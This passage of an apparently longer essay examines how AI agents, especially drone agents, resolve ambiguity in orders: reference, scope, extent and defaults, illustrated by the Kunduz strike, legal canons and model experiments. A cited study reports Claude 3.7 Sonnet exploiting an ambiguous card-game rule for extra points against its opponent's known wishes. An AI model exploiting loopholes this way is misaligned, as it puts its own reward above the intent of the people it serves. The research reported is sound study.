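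The firing lasted about 29 minutes. The investigation found that it killed 30 people and injured 37. Doctors Without Borders (2016) reported 42 deaths, including 14 of its staff. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* acknowledges the higher figure and explains that the government relied mainly on MSF's casualty estimates without independently verifying them.

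In a statement carried in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report on Afghan hospital attack ‘shocking,’ medical group says* (2015), MSF complained that people had died simply because the hospital was the closest large building to a field and roughly matched a description. The investigators blamed human error, made worse by exhaustion, poor procedures and broken equipment, so the strike was not a failure of language alone. But the crew had a description of the target and a set of coordinates that disagreed, and nothing in either one specifies which should take priority. An agent told to watch "the headquarters, the large building at this grid reference" would need a rule for resolving the same kind of conflict, which an instruction to be literal does not provide.

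One of the reforms avoided this difficulty. US forces began loading the no-strike list into aircraft systems before take-off, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). Software could check an agent's tool call against such a list. The check could block a building known to be wrong, however the agent had read the order, but it would not find the right one.

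### What coordinates leave open

A defender of the literal agent could reply that commanders should use coordinates instead of descriptions. Kunduz partly supports this. The coordinates were correct, and the crew would have found the right building if they had trusted the coordinates after returning to their normal orbit. For a fixed object whose position the commander knows, coordinates are usually better than "the large building near the field".

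Grid references identify only a place. A six-figure reference marks a square 100 metres across, which can hold a row of houses. An eight-figure reference marks a square ten metres across, but that can still contain several things, such as a building, the antenna on its roof and a van parked against its wall. An agent ordered to photograph "the target at" that position must decide which of them is the target.

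Boundaries raise a similar problem. An order to watch a headquarters might give coordinates for the middle of its main building, but the agent also needs to know whether the headquarters includes the yard, the outer wall and the guardhouse across the road. A commander could draw an outline instead of marking a point, which would often be sensible for a compound. The outline would settle which ground to watch, but not whether to keep watching a car that drives out through the gate.

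The object an order refers to can also move before the agent reaches it. Suppose a commander sees a truck at ten o'clock and orders the agent to photograph "the truck at this position", but the drone arrives at ten past to find a different truck there. The agent could photograph the new truck, search for the old one, or photograph the place regardless. The phrase could mean whichever truck is there now or the one the commander saw.

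A correct number is useful only if the recipient connects it to the right thing. At Bagram, staff had the hospital's exact coordinates but did not connect them with the hospital. The number can also be wrong at the source, as in 2001, when a reset GPS receiver caused an air strike on the wrong position.

Coordinates do move much of the choice from the agent to the commander, who chooses the building on a map. People who want a literal agent are asking for this, and it may be good enough for buildings and bridges. It cannot work for "a threat" in the Line Bravo order, because nobody can give coordinates for something that has not yet appeared.

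### Whether models notice an unclear reference

An agent could handle many of these problems if it noticed when a reference was unclear. It can't tell from the words alone, because "pick up the cup" is clear in a kitchen with one cup and unclear in a kitchen with three.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a test made up of 1,000 pairs of commands to a kitchen robot, each with a written list of the objects present. In one pair, the clear command is to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug. The ambiguous version replaces "a ceramic mug" with "a mug", and the kitchen contains both a ceramic and a glass one. The dataset covers other kinds of uncertainty as well as reference. In 42 per cent of the pairs, the missing information is the user's preference, so the robot should ask. In the rest, common sense or knowledge of kitchen safety should usually be enough.

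The experiment compared five methods of deciding when to ask, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Three of the methods relied on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses worked examples to keep enough candidate actions to include the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if only one candidate remains and asks if there are several. A method that recognised unclear commands would keep more candidates for "a mug" than for "a ceramic mug". With GPT-4, the best method did this in 20 per cent of such pairs. The best result for any model was 44 per cent, with Llama 3.

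In most set-ups, the robot either always asked for help or never did, and never asking was the more common failure. The models, especially the GPT ones, tended to score their first choice so far above the rest that only one candidate remained, so they picked a mug without showing the user that there had been a choice. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

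GPT-5, a newer model, did better at finding the missing object, though it still tended to give only one answer. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Some commands left out the object ("Stay away"), while others named only the object ("Table"). GPT-5 received the command, a description of the scene, a demonstration of the movement the user wanted and the shortest path between the same start and end points. Its task was to infer the full command that would explain the difference between the two paths, and to return every plausible answer.

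GPT-5's answers included the right command 76.4 per cent of the time, averaged over both kinds of omission. Blind guessing would have been right between a third and a half of the time, so the model clearly used the demonstration. But it offered only 1.12 readings per command on average. Some demonstrations may have pointed strongly to the wrong object, so a miss doesn't necessarily show that the model overlooked an ambiguity.

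The errors also affected the next step, in which GPT-4o had to mark the measurements of the scene that mattered to the command. Of the measurements it marked, 53 per cent were relevant when it worked from the vague command, 71 per cent when GPT-5 had completed the command by guessing the referent, and 79 per cent when the command had been clear from the start.

*Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how an agent turns an order into tool calls. Four of the researchers typed 484 commands to a simulated household robot, some while it was in the middle of a task. A model had to turn each command into a sequence of function calls, using a record of the objects under discussion, the objects in view and the previous plan. A sequence counted as correct only if every action and every object matched,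 so picking up the wrong potato was an error. With five similar examples in the prompt, gpt-5-mini was right 67 per cent of the time and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 59 per cent.

Those scores also count mistakes that are not about reference. In one exchange, the robot was holding an egg when the user typed "actually take it to the pot". GPT-4.1 correctly took "it" to be the egg, but its plan began with picking up the egg, which the robot was already holding. The scoring was also very strict. Even when the prompt included the test command and its correct answer, gpt-5-mini matched that answer only 88 per cent of the time.

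During data collection, the researchers saw each plan before the robot carried it out, and they corrected about a fifth of them. When they checked the data afterwards, they found errors they had missed in some of the commands given mid-task. A person approving plans therefore catches some wrong referents but not all, even when they gave the command themselves and know which potato they meant.

The experiment could not show whether the models noticed an unclear reference, because the prompt required a sequence of actions in reply to every command and included no action for asking which thing was meant. Many tool definitions have the same effect. A field for a vehicle or a target accepts one valid identifier, so an agent that notices two possible bridges can record only one, and the finished call looks the same whether the agent was certain or guessing. A developer could add a field for other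 candidates or a tool for asking a question, but would still have to work out when the agent should use it.

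## Scope: what each part of the order applies to

An agent may know exactly which boats, doors and lines an order refers to and still not know what to do about them. The order "do not engage all targets" could forbid engaging any target or only forbid engaging the whole list, even if the commander and the agent agree on which targets are listed and what "engage" means. The meaning depends on the scope of "not", which is the part of the order it applies to.

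### One sentence, several orders

If "not" applies to "all", the agent must leave at least one target alone. If "all" applies to the whole prohibition, the agent must leave every target alone. With E(x) for "the agent engages x", the two orders are

¬∀x E(x)  and  ∀x ¬E(x)

With ten targets, there are 1,024 combinations an agent could engage, including none. The first order permits 1,023 of these, and the second permits one.

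"Each team will cover an exit" can mean that each team covers some exit, possibly a different one for each, or that every team covers the same exit. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, note that in sentences of this pattern the second reading describes a special case of the first. So if four teams all stand at the north door, they have obeyed the order on both readings. An agent that looked for an action to satisfy every reading could therefore send every team to one door and leave the other exits uncovered.

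"The drones will only photograph the boats at night" might rule out attacking the boats, photographing the trucks, or photographing by day. A speaker usually stresses a word to show which is meant, but speech-recognition software that outputs plain text discards the stress.

Lists can also make an order's scope ambiguous. The order "report vehicles and boats over ten metres" requires an agent to report a five-metre pickup truck if the length limit applies only to boats, but to ignore it if the limit applies to both.

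### The Line Bravo order in full

In the Line Bravo order, as Breaking Defense quoted it, the exception "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" follows instructions to hold position, conserve battery and wait. Grammatically, the exception can apply to waiting alone, to conserving and waiting, or to all three. The second reading is the least natural because the instructions form a single list, but a commander might well want a drone to stay where it is and stop saving power once there is a threat to observe.

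"Unless" is itself less clear than it seems. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates rules for robots into logic, follows the philosopher W. V. Quine in defining "A unless B" as "if not B, then A":

¬B → A

One of its examples is a robot that should open the curtains unless the user is undressed. By this definition, the rule applies only when the user is dressed, so a robot that opened the curtains on an undressed user would not have broken it.

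People hear more than the logical definition. Someone who hears "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" usually infers that they won't get the money if they don't mow. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how hearers strengthen "if" to "if and only if". Since "unless" amounts to "if not", the same strengthening turns the order into "hold if and only if no threat crosses", and a drone that keeps holding after a threat crosses has disobeyed. The table below calls the logical definition the one-way sense and the strengthened version the two-way sense.

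The order also leaves open what happens if the threat turns back after two minutes. The exception might be permanent once a threat has crossed, or it might last only while a threat is over the line. Three places to attach "unless", two senses of the word and two answers about withdrawal make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 readings. Each row of the table covers two of them, which differ only in the last column.

| "Unless" applies to | Sense | While the threat is over the line | After the threat withdraws (exception permanent / exception over) |
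|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | One-way | Stays in place on low power; may act without new orders or go on waiting | May still act without orders / must wait again |
| Waiting | Two-way | Stays in place on low power; must act without new orders, perhaps by turning its camera towards the threat | Must go on acting without orders / must wait again |
| Conserving and waiting | One-way | Stays in place; may use full power and act, or carry on as before | May still use full power and act / must save power and wait again |
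| Conserving and waiting | Two-way | Stays in place; must stop saving power and act, perhaps by tracking the threat with every sensor | Must go on acting at full power / must save power and wait again |
| All three | One-way | May leave, perhaps to follow the threat, or carry on as before | May still leave / must hold, save power and wait again |
| All three | Two-way | Must leave and act, perhaps by following the threat or retreating from it | Must not go back to holding / must hold, save power and wait again |

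No single behaviour satisfies all twelve readings. If "unless" applies to waiting alone, the drone must stay in place when a threat crosses, but if it applies to all three instructions in the two-way sense, the drone must leave. An agent could pick the least risky reading, but it would need a ranking of the risks, which the order doesn't provide.

But the drone behaves the same way on every reading until a threat crosses the line. Before then, a commander could rehearse the order for a week and learn nothing about which reading the agent had adopted, because the drone would hold, save power and wait each time.

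In every row, the "unless" clause also applies to waiting, so once a threat has crossed, all twelve readings let the drone act without further tasking, and half require it to. None of them determines what it should do. The "perhaps" entries in the table are guesses, and warning the threat off or attacking it would fit the wording equally well. If the drone leaves and later has to hold again, the order doesn't determine whether it should return to its old position or hold at the new one.

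Most officers would probably read the exception as ending all three instructions and expect the drone to watch the threat and report it. That seems the best reading, but it depends on knowing why people post a drone behind a line.

### Extent: how far the order reaches

"Do not fly over the school" has no scope ambiguity, since "not" can apply to only one thing. The agent still has to decide whether the ban holds tomorrow and whether it covers the playground or the nursery next door. Even a complete diagram of the sentence would not answer these questions, because they are about extent, which is how far an order reaches in time, in place and to cases it does not name.

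When the Line Bravo order arrives, a threat might already be over the line. A truck might drive round the end of the line, or stop a metre short and fire across it. A hostile vehicle on the near side might cross the line as it leaves, which is a crossing by a threat but hardly a reason to stop holding.

Robotics researchers run into extent when they translate commands into formulas. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, work with a logic in which F means "at some time" and G means "at every time" within a stated interval. Their rules turn "Reach B within 10 seconds while avoiding A" into

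F[0,10] B ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

A robot that reaches B after four seconds must therefore stay out of A for another six, and after that it may enter. Both the requirement and the permission come from a rule that gives avoiding A the same time limit as reaching B, not from the English sentence. The method also needs explicit times, which the Line Bravo order lacks. According to the paper, commands without them require additional assumptions.

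A model that reads orders narrowly still has to interpret their scope. A developer can tune a model not to extend an instruction to cases it doesn't mention, but the model must still decide whether "the school" includes the playground.

### A fixed rule for attaching phrases

A defender of the literal agent could accept all this and propose a rule that a modifier always attaches to the nearest phrase it can grammatically go with. The agent would then need no theory of what the commander wanted, and anyone who knew the rule could predict the agent's reading.

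Under this rule, "unless" in the Line Bravo order applies only to waiting, and the drone has to stay put on low power while a threat goes past. Fushimi and colleagues report a worse case. They used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, on a command that gives a robot 10 seconds to reach B, then 15 more to reach C "while avoiding A". The parser gave 99 per cent of its weight to a reading in which the robot has to avoid A only after reaching B. If A is a minefield, the robot may drive through it on the way to B. The weights score possible sentence structures, so they are not evidence that 99 per cent of people would mean this.

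Lawyers call the nearest-phrase rule the last-antecedent canon. The U.S. Supreme Court (2016) applied it in *Lockhart v. United States*, a case about a mandatory minimum sentence for people with certain earlier convictions. The statute listed aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, and "abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward" (quoted in LawProse's *Last-Antecedent Canon vs. Series-Qualifier Canon*). Lockhart had an earlier conviction for sexual abuse of an adult. The Court held, six to two, that "involving a minor or ward" applied only to the last item, so his conviction counted.

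In her dissent, U.S. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan relied on a different rule, the series-qualifier canon. Under this rule, a modifier applies to the whole list if it fits the earlier items as well as the last. Kagan argued that if a friend hopes to meet an actor, director or producer involved with a new Star Wars film, nobody thinks that just any actor will do.

Five years later, in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid*, the U.S. Supreme Court preferred Kagan's rule. The justices had to decide whether "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to both verbs in "store or produce" or only to "produce", and they chose both. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had written the *Lockhart* opinion, also wrote this one, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. BriefCatch's *Textualism Whiplash* reports that in *Duguid* she explained the difference by calling the last-antecedent canon "context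 dependent".

The two fixed rules give opposite results, and the words of a statute don't indicate which to use. According to *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent* (2022), Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, whose handbook includes both canons, concede that opposing sides almost always appeal to different canons. *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon* (Crews, 2021) argues that the version of that canon in *Facebook* does not necessarily describe ordinary English.

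The canons also have exceptions that depend on context. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lockhart v. United States* accepted that its rule "is not an absolute", because any reader of "the laws, the treaties, and the constitution of the United States" applies "of the United States" to all three items. One standard treatise applies the rule only "where no contrary intention appears", according to *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent, the Example in Barnhart*. The treatise adds that a comma before the modifier is evidence that the modifier applies to the whole list.

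The published Line Bravo order has no comma before "unless". If an officer spoke the order and paused there for breath, speech-recognition software might insert one. A drone that followed the treatise would then treat all three instructions as suspended when a threat crosses, so a comma that no human wrote would determine whether it could leave its post.

An army could still choose one canon, drop the exceptions, write it into a regulation and train officers to speak accordingly. The best models could probably follow that canon. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules containing "not" and told them which of four differing formal conventions to use to interpret the rules. Two frontier models answered every question in the main test correctly, while the strongest open-source model scored between 59 and 74 per cent, depending on the convention.

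Such an agent would be predictable, and that might be worth the trouble for some units. But the people who wrote the regulation would have chosen the reading, and if an officer forgot the regulation under fire, the agent would carry out a different order from the one the officer intended.

### How models choose a reading

Another fixed rule would give the earlier of two words the wider scope. "A drone will watch every exit" would then always mean that a single drone watches all of them, which may be impossible if the building has doors on four sides. Linguists once tried to determine scope from the surface structure of sentences. According to *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, the theory could not handle "In this office somebody speaks every official language of the UNO", which can be true of an office where nobody speaks more than one of them.

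Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, provide data for estimating how many errors this rule would cause. They collected 153 sentences with two possible scopes, keeping those where at least three-quarters of people preferred the same reading. A model was given each sentence with two statements, one for each reading, and had to choose the more likely one. GPT-4 chose the preferred reading 98 per cent of the time, and a new group of people did so 90 per cent of the time. When given only the two statements, GPT-4 chose the preferred reading 75 per cent of the time.

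The preferred reading followed the surface order in 112 of the 153 sentences, so an agent with the fixed rule would have scored 73 per cent, slightly worse than GPT-4 did without seeing the sentence. On a larger set of 837 sentences, many of which GPT-4 had helped to generate, the rule would have scored 64 per cent, while GPT-4 scored 96. The researchers selected sentences with clear preferences and added examples of rarer patterns, so these figures don't show how often the rule would fail in ordinary orders. But they do suggest that an agent should use knowledge of the world to find the reading people want.

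Not every model does this well. Fang and colleagues tested seven small, older models on sentences like "A child climbed every tree". People tend to picture one child climbing all the trees, but most of the models leaned towards different children climbing different trees. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) used Turkish sentences in which a clause could attach to either of two nouns. People favoured the reading that described the more plausible event, but plausibility had a weak, unstable or reversed effect on the tested models.

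Choosing a good reading is also different from noticing that there are others. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, built a test of 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. They asked GPT-4 to write out the possible meanings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted its answers 32 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for versions by linguists. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76 per cent of the pairs of meanings, agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

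Scope accounted for only about 8 per cent of a sample of the ambiguous cases, so Kamath and colleagues put some of their own scope sentences into Liu and colleagues' true-or-false format. GPT-4 scored 64 per cent, where guessing would score 50. So although GPT-4 nearly always picked the reading people preferred, it was poor at reporting what else a sentence could mean. An agent like that would usually do the right thing, but it would not warn the commander when it was wrong.

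Newer models are better at listing readings, at least with help. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating requirements for groups of machines into logic. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" can mean that each rover can do this alone or that the rovers can do it together. The prompt told the models to give every reading of such sentences, and an answer counted as correct only if it included both readings. GPT-5.4 scored 69 per cent without worked examples and 86 per cent with them on the whole test, which also included unambiguous sentences and other kinds of ambiguity.

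Fushimi and colleagues gave ChatGPT five ambiguous robot commands with 14 readings in total, and it found 11. It missed both readings of the command to reach B and then C while avoiding A. In each of its answers, the ban on entering A began only when the robot reached C.

The models in these experiments were asked for the possible readings, but a commander in a hurry will not ask for them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification on their own. The paper suggests that training rewards models for answers that people rate as helpful, and so teaches them to hide their doubts.

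A model that notices two readings of an order may choose between them for reasons the commander would not like. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to earn as many points as possible in a card game. Under one rule, a card that "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'" earned 10 points, and any other card earned 90. The model held a black, heart-shaped card with an H, which earns 10 points if the rule means "(diamond and white) or H" and 90 if it means "diamond and (white or H)". Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked through the first grouping, arrived at 10 points, then wrote out both groupings and claimed 90.

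The researchers paired each case with one in which the payoffs were reversed, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would gain nothing overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most of the three proprietary models, but it fell far short of always choosing the grouping that earned it more points. It always answered correctly when asked whether the opponent would want it to get more points or fewer, so it understood the opponent's wishes.

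A drone agent has goals besides the order. If the developer's system prompt tells it to track as many threats as possible, it has a reason to apply "unless" to all three instructions, so that it can leave its post and follow the truck. If the prompt tells it to make the batteries last, it has a reason to apply "unless" only to the instruction to wait. The two agents would act differently when a threat crossed Line Bravo, and the wording of the order would permit both actions.

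## Defaults: what the order leaves unsaid

Suppose the commander and the agent agree that a threat over Line Bravo ends all three instructions, so the drone may leave its post. The order still doesn't specify the drone's speed or route, whether it should report by radio, or what it should do if the link fails on the way. The drone will do something about each of these, and whatever it does is a default.

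Even very simple orders leave things out. Holder puts "Carry this object from point A to point B" at the bottom of his scale of robot behaviours, but the robot still has to choose its own path around obstacles. An order to clear a route before a unit departs is higher on the scale. To follow it, the robot needs to know how sure it must be that an alley is clear before it moves on, and a soldier giving the order probably wouldn't realise that it involves such a threshold. Holder mentions 70 and 90 per cent as possible values.

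### Why an order cannot list everything

Computer scientists ran into this difficulty when they tried to make programs reason about actions in formal logic. In 1969, John McCarthy and Pat Hayes described the frame problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the difficulty is to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The encyclopedia gives an example with one rule for painting an object and another for moving it. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the two rules do not establish that it is still blue, because neither specifies that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

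A programmer can add a rule that moving an object does not change its colour, but covering M actions and N properties takes almost M × N such rules. A drone with 20 kinds of action and 50 properties would need nearly 1,000 rules. Commanders face a similar problem. When they tell a drone under radio silence to move to the bridge, they do not add that the silence continues, that the altitude limit still applies and that the camera should stay as it is.

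The usual solution is to assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. By extension, a drone ordered to move while under radio silence would keep its radio off. That is probably right, but the commander may have imposed silence only to hide the drone's old position, and may expect to hear from it once it moves. The assumption also has exceptions that nobody lists in advance. For example, a drone that flies behind a hill may lose its radio link, even though no rule about moving mentions the radio.

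The encyclopedia describes the logical problem as more or less solved. Philosophers still argue about the broader problem of how a machine could tell what is relevant to its task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the newly exposed shelf matters more. Language models often guess well what is relevant without working from a list of rules about painting and moving, thanks to the same training that leads them to mow grass rather than slice it.

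The qualification problem concerns what must be true for an action to work. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always add another condition. An order to fly up a valley similarly assumes that the aircraft's rotors are sound, that the valley isn't full of smoke and that friendly artillery isn't firing across it.

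McCarthy imagines giving someone a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The solver, whom McCarthy calls a dunce, suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When he hears that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies that it doesn't exclude one either. After the questioner excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he is shown the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

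The dunce takes the puzzle very literally in one sense, since nothing he proposes contradicts it. But he makes two opposite mistakes about what it omits. He assumes he can use helicopters and then worries about leaks, though the puzzle mentions neither. A drone agent told to watch the far bank could make both mistakes. It might take over another unit's drone because nobody had forbidden this, or refuse to launch because nobody had confirmed that the propellers were sound.

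McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is to assume that the only obstacles are those implied by the known facts. If someone adds that the boat has a leak, the assumption no longer rules one out. He warned, however, that this is safe only in puzzles, where solvers and setters share the convention. A person or a drone at a real river should treat the assumption as a conjecture.

### Rules that give way to new facts

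In classical logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. Defaults do not work like that, since a drone that assumes its route is safe should stop assuming it when someone fires at it. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, which he published in a journal the following year, proposed a logic whose default conclusions are beliefs that later observations can overturn. Its rules have the form

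(γ : θ) / τ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains that if γ is known and there is no evidence that θ is false, one may infer τ. A programmer might write this rule for a drone that loses its link:

(link lost : free to return) / return

The drone does not have to prove that it is free to return. It goes home unless it has evidence against this, such as a report of air defences on the way. But the programmer might also have written a rule for drones with orders to hold:

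(ordered to hold : free to stay) / stay

The drone cannot both return and stay, so applying either rule blocks the other. The same facts and rules therefore allow two complete sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions. The drone returns in one and stays in the other.

The encyclopedia distinguishes two ways to handle such conflicts. A bold reasoner works out each set of conclusions and may then choose between them on other grounds, such as preferences or values. A cautious reasoner accepts neither of the disputed conclusions. Caution is reasonable when deciding what to believe, but a drone in flight has to do something. If it is circling when its software reaches neither conclusion, it will presumably keep circling, which is what the second rule would have required.

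A programmer can resolve the conflict by ranking the rules, perhaps so that a lost link overrides an order to hold, but the order itself does not contain that ranking.

### Doing nothing is also a default

A literal agent that does nothing about matters the order doesn't mention still relies on a default, because there are several ways to do nothing. One is to keep everything as it was. Another is to treat silence as a "no", which logicians call the closed-world assumption. In the encyclopedia's example, a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database tells the client that there isn't one, assuming that the database is complete.

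The table applies these two rules, and a third that follows usual practice, to the order "go to the bridge and photograph it", given to a drone that is already flying and sending video. The entries are invented.

| Unstated matter | Keep things as they are | Treat silence as "no" | Follow usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Keep the present speed | No answer, since the drone must fly at some speed | Use the normal cruising speed |
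| Route | Keep the present heading, which may miss the bridge | No answer, since the order mentions no route | Take the shortest path that avoids known air defences |
| Radio | Go on sending video | Send nothing | Send the photograph, then stop transmitting |
| Link failure | Carry on to the bridge | Stop, since nobody authorised flight without a link | Return to the launch point after two minutes |

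If an order doesn't mention the radio, a drone that keeps sending video may reveal its position, while one that goes silent may leave the commander without the photograph. Either can be described as having done nothing about the radio. The closed-world assumption is also risky if the list is incomplete. A program that checks buildings against a no-strike list, as the reforms after Kunduz made possible, treats a building missing from the list as one that nobody objects to striking. Legal limits are another default, since they apply to every order even if nobody mentions them.

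A new order can also leave open what happens to the previous one. In the household experiments by Stoyanchev and colleagues, a user could interrupt a robot that was making coffee and tell it to wash the dirty cup first. The correct plan was to wash the cup and then go on making coffee. If the command had been just "wash the cup", a robot that washed it and stopped would have followed the command literally but left the coffee unmade. The researchers had to distinguish between resuming a plan from the first action the robot had not tried and resuming it from the action that had failed. Both language models in the study did worse at interpreting commands given mid-task.

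### Even the formal "literal listener" needs a prior

Researchers who model conversation mathematically have a precise idea of a listener who goes by literal meaning. The Rational Speech Act framework starts with a "literal listener", written L0. It then adds a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a more sophisticated listener who reasons about the speaker. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) describes L0 as interpreting an utterance by its literal meaning alone. The formula, which *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) gives with slightly different letters, is

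L0(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)

Here u is the utterance and s is a possible state of the world. L0(s | u) is the probability the listener gives s after hearing u, and P(s) is the prior, the probability the listener gave s beforehand. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that they add up to 1.

The words therefore only rule out states. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) describes the listener as updating prior beliefs, and those beliefs determine how probability is divided among the remaining states. Modellers often give every state the same prior probability, as *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) does unless it notes otherwise. With equal priors, if the possible objects are a blue square, a blue circle and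 a green square, a listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of one half.

The model is about what a listener believes, and an order calls for an action. The formula can be adapted by replacing each state s with an action a:

L0(a | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(a) × P(a)

In this adapted version, which is not part of the published model, ⟦u⟧(a) is 1 if the action satisfies the order, and P(a) is the weight the agent gave to the action beforehand. Suppose a commander says "send a drone to the bridge" and the area contains a road bridge and a railway bridge. Flying to either satisfies the order, so both get a 1. If the prior weights are 0.5 each, the results are too, and the agent needs a further rule, such as a coin toss, to break the tie. If the order is the same but the weights are 0.9 for the road bridge and 0.1 for the railway bridge, the results are 0.9 and 0.1, and an agent that takes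 the most probable action flies to the road bridge.

The same holds for any two actions a and b that satisfy an order and have some prior weight:

L0(a | u) / L0(b | u) = P(a) / P(b)

The words of the order can exclude the school or the harbour, but they don't favour one bridge over the other.

A literal agent that gives every option equal weight still adds something to the words, because the weights depend on how somebody has divided up the options. If the software lists the north end of the road bridge, the south end of the road bridge and the railway bridge as three destinations, each gets a third, so the road bridge gets two thirds instead of the half it would get if each bridge were listed once. McCarthy had a related doubt about using probabilities for his puzzle. People settle on the normal interpretation before they consider sea monsters at all, so something has already selected the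 possibilities they might assign probabilities to.

### An experiment with a literal speaker

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested how language models fill gaps in instructions, and whether they stop relying on context when a speaker makes it unreliable. A model had to follow two speakers' instructions for building structures out of coloured blocks, giving each block's coordinates and colour. "Pragmatic Pia" left out a detail only when the context supplied it, while "Literal Lisa" sometimes left out a detail when the context suggested the wrong one.

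Each speaker gave 20 instructions. Eight were fully specified, and 12 were underspecified, leaving out a detail the builder needed. Six of these omitted the colour of the blocks and six the number. If Pia asked for three blue blocks and then a stack of two blocks beside them, the natural inference was that the second stack should also be blue. This kind of inference was always right with Pia, but wrong for eight of Lisa's 12 underspecified instructions. The builder learned the intended structure after each attempt, so it could notice the difference.

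In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On fully specified instructions, all three built more than 95 per cent of the structures correctly and gave average ratings above 3.85, regardless of speaker. On underspecified instructions, confidence was lower with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5.

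The second experiment, an interactive benchmark called Build What I Mean, replaced the ratings with a chance to ask one question per structure. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. The first two rows of the table come from the confidence experiment and the others from the interactive one.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
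| Followed the context with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Followed the context with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Average questions to Pia | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.50 |
| Average questions to Lisa | 0 | 12.00 | 9.50 |
| Structures correct, both speakers | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest drop in confidence with Lisa, but it never asked her anything. Gemini asked about practically every gap, including those that Pia's context would have filled. On average, Claude asked Lisa just one more question than Pia. When the researchers asked for a comparison of the speakers, all the models correctly said that Pia was easier to follow, but they attributed this to Lisa leaving out more, when in fact both speakers left things out equally often.

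People did distinguish between the speakers. Half of the human participants asked at least one question, although they received no answers. Those participants asked questions about 37.1 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 per cent of Pia's.

The makers of all three models have since released newer ones, which may well ask better questions. But even a builder who knows that Lisa means only what she says can't place a block without a colour. "Stack two blocks" doesn't specify one, so the builder must reuse the last colour, pick another or ask.

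### When asking is worth it

The scoring rules make it possible to calculate when a builder should ask. If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Asking a question and then building the correct structure scores 10 − 5 = 5. Guessing scores 20p − 10 on average, where p is the probability that the guess is right, so asking is better when p is below 0.75. The contextual guess is always right with Pia, so a builder who has learned this should never ask her. It is right for only a third of Lisa's underspecified instructions, so the builder should ask about all of them.

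A builder who did that and made no other mistakes would score 200 points with Pia and 140 with Lisa, or 340 in total. A builder who asked both speakers about every gap would score 280, and one who always followed the context without asking would score 240. The published averages work out to about 225 points for Claude, 184 for GPT-5.1 and 166 for Gemini. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but lost nearly 120 points by asking questions.

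Gemini also got about one structure in seven wrong, even though it had asked about nearly every gap. The break-even point of 75 per cent applies only if the builder uses the answer correctly. If the builder might still fail, asking is worthwhile only when the answer raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points.

For a drone, the stakes would be different. Suppose a right action is worth G, a wrong one loses L and a question costs c. If the answer guarantees success, asking pays when

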